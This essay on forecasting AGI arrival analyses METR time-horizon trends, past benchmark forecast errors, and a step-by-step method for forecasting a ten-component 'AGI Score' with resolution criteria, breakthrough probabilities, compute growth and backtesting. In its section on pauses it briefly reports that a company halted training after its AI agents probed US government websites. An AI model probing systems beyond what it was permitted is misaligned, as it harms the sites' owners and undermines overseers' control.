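METR's data don't show which growth curve is right in the longer run. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a statistical reanalysis, estimates a doubling time of 4.3 months if growth is steadily exponential, but finds that other growth paths fit about as well. It also argues that METR's 80% horizons are roughly ten times too long because METR treats all tasks of a given length as equally hard. Some are much harder than others, and the hard ones reduce an agent's reliability more than the easy ones raise it. Correcting this would lower every model's horizon without much changing how fast horizons grow, and would move projected dates by no more than about a year.

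The more serious disagreement is about work outside the test. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares the extrapolations with data OpenAI and Google have published on how their own staff use AI. He finds that models manage much shorter tasks in this work, and that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend. METR itself describes its tasks as cleaner than real work.

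The rate may also be changing again. In November 2026 METR estimated that AI capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* gives the uncertainty range as 1.3 to 3 times, and says the acceleration is clear only when the company's unreleased models are included. The reported trend for time horizons shows no such jump, since its doubling time of 3.6 months is longer than the 89 days METR estimated in January.

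### How far ahead, and in which direction

Of the test-score forecasts described here for about a year ahead or less, 11 were too low and five were too high. The count includes Steinhardt's own two forecasts and the *AI 2027* figure for SWE-bench Verified. Two of the low forecasts, the survey's medians for RE-Bench and FrontierMath, were almost exact. The largest underestimate was nearly 38 points, and the largest clear overestimate was ten.

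The forecasts have therefore tended to underestimate progress, but these 16 are much weaker evidence than 16 independent forecasts would be, because some of their errors are related. Three of the five overestimates were for SWE-bench Verified, and reasoning models probably explain several of the underestimates.

People also remember some forecasts better than others. The 12.7% forecast for MATH is a standard example of how AI surprises forecasters, while the much better forecasts for the following year get far less attention. A record built from famous cases will look worse and more one-sided than the full set of forecasts. The AI Digest survey is more useful because its organisers fixed the questions in advance and reported all the answers. Its median forecast was within eight points of the actual score on three of the five benchmarks, and too low by 13 and 20 points on the other two.

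Timing also biases the record. A forecast of 33% by 2030 is proved wrong as soon as a model scores 34%, even if that happens in 2026, but a forecast of 90% by 2030 cannot be proved too high until 2030. The long-range forecasts known to have failed so far are therefore nearly all underestimates, and some overestimates have not yet reached their dates. Enough time has passed for overestimates to show in Thompson's countdown, where every line that came due had been too early.

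A forecaster who has a good trend and makes some allowance for new methods can often predict a single test score about a year ahead to within 10 or 20 points, and an average of many tests more closely. Errors can be larger on a test where scores have just begun to climb. In the backtests of straight and logit lines on the ARC and FrontierMath tests, some forecasts missed by more than 20 points. Progress can quickly outpace even skilled forecasters' predictions. Ajeya Cotra, who came third of the 421 in the AI Digest survey, published predictions for 2026 on her blog Planned Obsolescence in January, and by early March her forecast for the 50% time horizon already looked clearly too low.

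There is very little evidence on how forecasts more than two years ahead have fared. The forecasters who expected MATH scores to reach about 50% in 2025 saw scores pass that level within a year of the forecast. The baseline extrapolation extends almost three and a half years past GPT-5's release.

The record also comes almost entirely from mathematics, programming and similar subjects, where a computer can check answers and developers can train models against those checks. METR's November update included work that needs judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

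Forecasters have usually underestimated test scores, but this gives only limited support for moving the AGI Score forecast earlier than January 2029. They were most cautious about mathematics, hacking and programming. GPT-5 already has full marks for mathematics, and the AGI Score has no component for hacking or programming. More than half of the missing points are in long-term memory and speed, and nobody seems to have published a forecast for either whose date has passed.

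Skill at forecasting test scores does not carry over to forecasting when AGI will arrive. In the AI Digest survey, respondents who expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030 predicted the benchmark scores about as well as those who expected it later.

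## Building a forecast that can be defended

To improve on a line through two scores, a forecaster has to do much of the work before fitting a curve. In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) audited the public data behind dated AI forecasts and found them insufficient for the analysis he had planned. He argues that a defensible forecast should state its target, the tests and their versions, the exact system with its tools and computing budget, the data that connect progress to its causes, how far its sources depend on one another, and a plan for checking the method on past data. His audit covers a selection of 62 AI systems, so its percentages don't describe the whole field, but his requirements apply well to the AGI Score.

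### Wording the question

A forecast needs a resolution criterion, an exact and checkable condition for deciding whether the event has happened. Without one, a forecaster and a critic can both claim to have been right, as they could after GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3. For the AGI Score, the criterion might be that by 31 December 2030 a publicly available AI system scores more than 95 points in total and at least eight in every component, according to the median of five named graders.

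That fixes the threshold, the graders and the deadline, but still leaves room for dispute. A forecaster should settle the following points in writing before anyone grades a new model. Hendrycks and colleagues leave several of them to the grader.

| Open point | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Notes that the system writes for itself | About six of the ten storage points depend on whether graders allow them |
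| Software around the model | It changed GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 by 37 points |
| Delay before a memory test | "48 hours' worth of experiences" could mean a two-day wait or an equivalent amount of text, sound and video |
| Reminders | One storage test checks whether a system follows a user's preferences unprompted, so a general permission to prompt would spoil it |
| Access to the tests | Four points depend on visual and verbal puzzles from two private sets that Hendrycks and colleagues hold |
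| The date that counts | Graders may need months, so a system released in December 2030 might get its score in 2031 |

The computing budget could matter even more. According to *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, an essay from the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, a customer who pays 100,000 times more for a model to think longer can get abilities about two years early. If that is right, a criterion with no spending limit could resolve about two years before one that allows only ordinary use.

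The forecaster also has to say whether a system counts if a company uses it only internally. The public may not care about such systems, but a safety regulator probably does. Once the wording is final, it should change only through a declared revision. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, the AGI Score's ten domains have this protection.

### Scoring more models

Costa treats a test result as something that a model, a test and a procedure produce together. In simplified form,

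score = f(ability; prompts and software, computing budget, grader) + error,

where f depends on the test and its version. A forecaster wants to know how ability changes, so everything else has to stay the same from one model to the next. For the AGI Score, that means grading old and new models from several companies with one protocol, and giving GPT-4 and GPT-5 new grades as part of the same exercise.

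More models make the slope more certain. Suppose a score typically strays three points from the trend, because of grading errors or because a model is unusually good or bad for its time. Two models released 2.4 years apart, like GPT-4 and GPT-5, then give a slope with a standard error of about 1.8 points a year. Eight models released at half-year intervals reduce that error to about 0.9. With eight models, the forecaster can also estimate from the data how far scores typically stray, instead of assuming three points.

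Extra graders help less when their errors have a common cause. If five graders each make independent errors of about three points, their average is typically off by 1.3 points. But if half the variance comes from a shared source, such as the same reading of the rule on notes, the average is off by 2.3 points, and even a thousand graders can't get it below 2.1. Recruiting graders from separate teams is therefore better. In Costa's audit, 52 of the 71 substantive measurements came from METR's time-horizon programme, which he calculates is equivalent to having only 1.85 equally represented sources.

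The graders also need to be independent of the developers. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the policy research organisation RAND, recounts that OpenAI funded FrontierMath and had access to most of its problems and solutions, and that the contributing mathematicians learned this only when OpenAI announced a model's results. Meta submitted a specially tuned Llama 4 model to a public leaderboard that differed substantially from the version it released. Graders can avoid being given a special version by testing only the models that customers get. To address training on test material, Hendrycks and colleagues recommend rephrasing the questions or using similar new ones.

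Tests also become too easy for newer models, and their replacements can stretch the scale. Costa compared seven models on METR's old and new task sets. When the time horizon doubled on the old set, it rose by a factor of about 2.3 on the new one, with a 95% interval from 2.0 to 2.6. A forecaster who joined the two series end to end would have mistaken some of that stretch for faster progress. Costa estimates that detecting a stretch half as large would take about 31 models with results on both sets.

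The AGI Score lets graders use the best tests available at the time, so they should regrade a fixed panel of models whenever they change a test. Costa recommends including open-weight models. Their developers publish the weights, so anyone can still run the models years later, whereas a company can change or withdraw a model it hosts.

The published results should include each grader's score for each component. If two graders give a system zero for storage and two give it six because they accept its notes as storage, the average is three, a score none of them gave.

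### Curves for some abilities, events for others

With enough scores, the forecaster can model each component on a scale that suits it. Points are too coarse for this because many depend on pass marks, so it is better to extrapolate the underlying measurement and convert the result to points at the end, with each component capped at ten. A logit scale can suit accuracy, and a logarithmic scale can suit reaction times because every halving counts the same. In logits, cutting a hallucination rate from 30% to the 5% pass mark covers the same distance as raising an accuracy from 70% to 95%. If the curve gives a 70% chance of passing a two-point test by a certain date, that test contributes 1.4 points on average.

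Curves need some measured progress to extend, and for long-term memory storage there is none. Khoja and Hiscott think it needs a breakthrough, so a forecaster can treat it as an event that has a probability q of happening in any given year. The chance that it happens within n years is

P(n) = 1 − (1 − q)^n,

because (1 − q)^n is the chance that n years pass without it. If q is 20% a year from the start of 2027, the chance of a breakthrough by the end of 2030 is 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59%.

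The value of q is hard to estimate. 80,000 Hours estimates that a new driver of AI progress, such as reasoning models, has recently arrived every one or two years, and that more fundamental advances, such as deep learning or the Transformer, come about once a decade. Most new drivers won't solve storage. If one arrives every year and a half and a third of them would solve it, the average wait is four and a half years, which makes q about 20%. The table compares this with two other assumptions, counting from the start of 2027.

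| Assumption | Yearly probability | By end of 2028 | By end of 2030 | By end of 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storage needs a once-a-decade advance | 10% | 19% | 34% | 61% |
| A third of new drivers would solve it | 20% | 36% | 59% | 87% |
| Any new driver would solve it | 50% | 75% | 94% | over 99% |

Khoja and Hiscott expect a standard breakthrough, which is a reason to doubt the first row but not a reason to choose the third. Researchers can make a breakthrough of that size without solving the problem that needs to be solved.

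A forecaster who can't choose between the rows should average their final probabilities, not the yearly ones. Weighting the rows equally gives a 62% chance by the end of 2030. Averaging the three values of q first gives 27% a year and a 71% chance, which is too high because it ignores the possibility that the problem is hard in every year. If 2027 and 2028 pass without a breakthrough, the hard case becomes more likely, and the estimated chance of one in the next year falls from 27% to 20%.

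Two more adjustments push the date back. A laboratory breakthrough must still be turned into a product before graders award the eight points. If that takes a year, the 59% falls to 49%. The yearly probability may also fall as the resources behind research grow more slowly. If it is 20% in each of 2027 and 2028 and 10% in each of the next two years, the chance by the end of 2030 is 48%, even without the delay.

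### When every component has to be ready

The forecaster now has a probability for each component by each date and has to combine them. If the criterion requires full marks on every component, the arrival date is the date the last component reaches full marks.

Suppose nine components each have a 95% chance of being complete by the end of 2030 and storage has a 50% chance. If they are independent, the chance that all ten are complete is

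0.95⁹ × 0.5 ≈ 32%.

The joint chance can't be higher than storage's own 50%, because storage has to be complete too. It reaches 50% if every other component is complete whenever storage is. If no two components ever fail together, it is 5%.

It is risky to infer a date for a full score from separate dates for each component, because a full score requires all ten to be complete. If each component had a 50% chance of being complete by 2030, and the components were independent, the chance of a full score by then would be about 0.1%. For a 50% chance of a full score, each component would need a chance of about 93%.

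Progress on the components is probably partly correlated, since better perception or faster growth in computing power would help several of them at once. Scenarios can represent this. Suppose fast and slow progress are equally likely. In the fast scenario, storage has an 80% chance and each of the others has 99%. In the slow one, storage has 20% and the others have 91%. Each component has the same overall probability as before, but the joint chance rises from 32% to 41%.

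A threshold of more than 95% in total is less strict, because the system can miss up to four points. The estimates below again treat the components as independent, and assume that each of the nine likelier ones loses two points if it isn't complete. If storage gets either full marks or nothing, the chance of passing is almost 50%, because the other nine components rarely lose more than four points between them, but a zero in storage always means failure. If there is also a 25% chance that storage is only two points short, the chance of passing rises to 73%. Partial success on storage, the hardest component, therefore matters a great deal under this threshold, though it would make no difference if the requirement were 100%.

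Adding the minimum of eight points in every component doesn't change the 73%, because no component that falls two points short drops below eight.

### Computing power, spending and AI's own research

All these probabilities depend on how fast the inputs to AI research grow. Ho and colleagues warn that extrapolating capability leaves out what drives the trend, and that AI systems could start to speed up research.

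Ideally, a forecaster would relate scores to the computing power used in training and then forecast the computing power, but there are hardly enough public data to do this. In Costa's sample, only seven of the 62 systems have both a training-compute estimate and a METR time horizon. Compute estimates are missing for 19 of the 27 closed systems, including all those from 2026. All 35 open-weight systems have compute estimates, but none has a time horizon. Most forecasters will therefore have to extrapolate by date and state their assumptions about the inputs separately.

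80,000 Hours expects the computing power available for AI to at least triple each year until 2028 and then probably grow more slowly. AI chips already take up around half of the most advanced manufacturing capacity, so displacing phone chips can't add much more. From 2029, equipment suppliers might be able to support only 20% annual growth in chip production. With better chips, that would give about 50% more computing power a year, and progress that used to take two years might take three to five. If the research workforce also stops growing quickly, it might take five to seven.

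If progress runs at half speed from the start of 2029, the effect depends on which curve the forecaster uses. The straight baseline hardly changes, because it is nearly at 100% by the end of 2028. The logit curve reaches 95% in March 2032 instead of August 2030.

Evidence from 2026 supports both faster and slower growth. Revenue is the clearest sign of faster growth. 80,000 Hours says the leading AI companies' revenue is about $100 billion a year, and that it grew threefold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at a 5.5-fold annual rate in 2026 through September. If that continued, companies could pay for much larger training runs than they can now. The essay also admits to underestimating recent progress in mathematics. The evidence for slower growth comes from reinforcement learning. It used a tiny share of training compute in 2024, so developers could increase it very quickly, but it now uses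 most of the total and can't grow much faster than the total does.

AI's contribution to research is harder to judge. 80,000 Hours cites surveys in which Anthropic's employees put the speed-up in their coding at 1.25 times and, seven months later, at four times. The AI Futures Project's more cautious estimate is that AI tools have made coders at AI companies about twice as productive, and that the trend would lead to a factor of 20 in 2028. However, faster coding speeds up only part of the work. If coding is a share s of the work and becomes u times faster, the whole job becomes

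1 / ((1 − s) + s/u)

times faster. With s at a half and u at 20, research speeds up by a factor of only 1.9. The RAND researchers add that more automation might merely keep progress at its current pace, if each advance is harder to find than the last. They also point out that the evidence comes largely from people at companies with an incentive to emphasise AI's contribution.

Companies can also slow down on purpose. *Path to Astra* (September 2026) says that OpenAI paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks in August and kept its largest planned training run on hold during that time. The Associated Press reported in September that OpenAI had paused training of its latest models after its agents probed US government websites, and that it would resume only when confident in additional safeguards. A short pause at one company delays AGI by at most the length of the pause, and may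 not delay it at all if a competitor reaches AGI first. A long pause across the industry would delay it much more.

Forecasters often leave such a pause out. 80,000 Hours, for example, gives its probabilities for different scenarios "absent a major pause". Readers who want the overall chance have to account for a possible pause themselves. If a forecaster gives a 40% chance without a long pause and 10% with one, and puts the chance of a long pause at 20%, the overall chance is 0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 10%, or 34%.

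### Checking the method against the past

The forecaster can now run the calculation thousands of times, drawing a different curve, set of weights, yearly probability and slowdown each time, much as in the uncertainty analysis that the OECD recommends for composite indicators. The share of runs that meet the criterion by the end of a given year is the estimated probability of meeting it by then. That share must be taken from all the runs, including those in which no system ever meets the criterion. The forecaster should also report the results for each curve and set of weights separately, so that readers can tell whether a combined figure of 50% comes from models that all give about 50%, or from half that give 10% and half that give 90%.

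Before trusting the result, the forecaster should backtest the method by applying it to old data and comparing its predictions with what happened. Costa asks for a frozen protocol, so that nobody can adjust the method after seeing how it does. For the AGI Score, the forecaster could fit the method to models released before the end of 2024, predict the best score a year later, then move the cut-off forward and repeat.

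Costa also asks for a proper scoring rule, which gives forecasters their best expected score when they state what they really believe. The simplest is the Brier score, (p − x)², where p is the stated probability, x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, and lower scores are better. Someone who gave 80% to an event scores 0.04 if it happened and 0.64 if it didn't. For ranges, the forecaster can count how often the true AGI score fell inside, which should be about four times in five for 80% ranges.

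The method also has to predict better than simple alternatives, such as assuming no change or extending a straight line in percentages or logits. A model with ten components and a dozen assumptions doesn't justify its added complexity if it predicts next year's score no better than a straight line does.

A backtest of this kind would still be weak. Six years of scores allow only about six separate one-year forecasts, and a method whose 80% ranges contain the score only half the time has an 11% chance of being right on at least five of the six. Nobody can backtest the date of a breakthrough in storage, because none has happened. The best check there is to publish the reasoning in steps and see which steps hold up.

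*My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), a post from the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, is a good example of a forecast that can be defended. After GPT-5, the post estimates about a 15% chance that AI research will be fully automated by the start of 2029, down from 25% at the start of 2025. Part of the reasoning is a 25% chance that AI will be able to do month-long tasks with 80% reliability by the start of 2028. Even if it can, the post considers full automation within the following year unlikely.

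Readers can check whether these numbers fit together. If "unlikely" means less than half, this route accounts for less than 12.5 of the 15 points. The rest must come from routes that miss the milestone, such as a breakthrough during 2028, and he gives no number for those.

Readers can also see which part of the forecast to change when new evidence arrives, which they couldn't do if it gave only the final 15%. He expected time horizons to double about every 170 days, which would let AI complete two-week tasks at 50% reliability around the start of 2028. With the doubling time of 3.6 months reported in November 2026, that would happen about a year earlier. The faster doubling is a reason to raise the first probability, but it has little bearing on how long the later steps would take.

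### What a rule-maker can use

Policymakers usually need to know the chance that AI will cross a threshold before a rule could take effect, rather than the year AGI will arrive. Suppose legislators start work in January 2027 and need two years. A system needs at least eight storage points to meet the criterion, so the chance that storage is ready by the end of 2028 is an upper limit on the chance that any system meets it by then. If a breakthrough takes a year to reach customers, it has to happen in 2027, and the upper limit is the yearly probability, between 10% and 50% in the table above.

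Even a range that wide can be enough to make a decision. If preparing a rule costs one unit, and lacking it when it is needed costs ten units more than having it, preparing is worthwhile whenever the chance of needing it is above 10%. Almost every forecast in the range then supports starting now. If preparing costs four units, the chance has to be above 40%, and the disagreement about storage affects the decision. The RAND researchers advise planners to prepare for a range of plausible futures rather than optimise for one estimate. They add that two people who accept the same forecast can reasonably choose differently because their aims, constraints and tolerance for risk differ.

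Officials have made little use of forecasts because they can't tell from an event's 20% probability whether a particular action would change it. A forecast would be more useful if it gave the chance that a system meets the criterion by 2030 both with and without a proposed limit on training runs.

Re-scoring on fixed dates would keep the forecast current. It would also keep good results from being overrepresented, as they would be if graders scored a new model only when it impressed them. The RAND researchers warn that annual assessments will be too slow if transformative AI emerges in the late 2020s. The baseline trend line rises about 12 points a year, or about six every six months, so scoring the best available models every January and July would be a reasonable minimum.

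Some results should prompt an earlier review. The RAND researchers suggest two: AI completing software projects of several weeks on its own, and AI automating more than half of AI research. For the AGI Score, the equivalent would be the first storage points under the strict rules, because the forecaster could then measure how fast the score rises instead of guessing when the breakthrough will happen.

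Writing the threshold into law as the point at which duties begin would be a mistake, because a developer could avoid those duties by leaving out speech recognition. An otherwise perfect system would score 96 in total, but its six points for hearing would be below the minimum of eight. Other developers might train for the tests to win publicity. The threshold is safer as a signal to review the rules.

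Forecasts can also change what they predict. The RAND researchers cite Moore's Law, which began as an observation about computer chips and became a target that companies felt they had to meet. A widely quoted date for a full AGI Score could attract investment that helps developers reach the score sooner, or alarm governments into delaying them. Forecasters can't remove this effect, but they can say whether they assumed governments would respond when they estimated the probability.

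### What is left for the score to do

A sceptic could fairly say that the AGI Score now has very little effect on the forecast. The estimated chance of a breakthrough in storage by the end of 2030 ranged from 34% to 94%, and the calculation used neither GPT-4's score of 27% nor GPT-5's 57%. The forecaster also had to judge how closely the components move together, when growth in computing power will slow and whether companies will pause. Such judgements are also unstable. 80,000 Hours gives its fastest scenario a 40% chance but concedes that its figures can easily move by 25 percentage points depending on the day.

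The sceptic is right that the two totals add almost nothing to a forecast that treats solving storage as an event, and more precise grades for GPT-4 and GPT-5 wouldn't change that. The component scores are more useful because they show that storage is the ability forecasters should worry about and define what would count as solving it. They would also show, within months of a new model's release, whether the forecast needs to change.

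Someone who names a year without using the score still makes implicit judgements about memory, computing power and pauses, but nobody can examine them. Such predictions have a poor record. The RAND researchers cite an analysis of 95 predictions about AI timelines in which experts' forecasts were indistinguishable from those of non-experts and from past failed predictions.

To test whether the AGI Score helps, two groups of forecasters could predict the same events a year ahead, such as whether a system will pass a given storage test. Only one group would see the component scores. If that group's Brier scores were no better than the other group's after a few rounds, forecasters could drop the AGI Score and keep the rest of the procedure.

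The RAND researchers also report a deeper objection, that there is no single threshold to forecast because AI may stay far ahead of people in some abilities and far behind in others. If so, the joint date may never come, but forecasts for each component would still be useful. A school considering AI tutors, for instance, needs to know when a system will remember a pupil from one week to the next, and can ignore the points awarded for rhythm.
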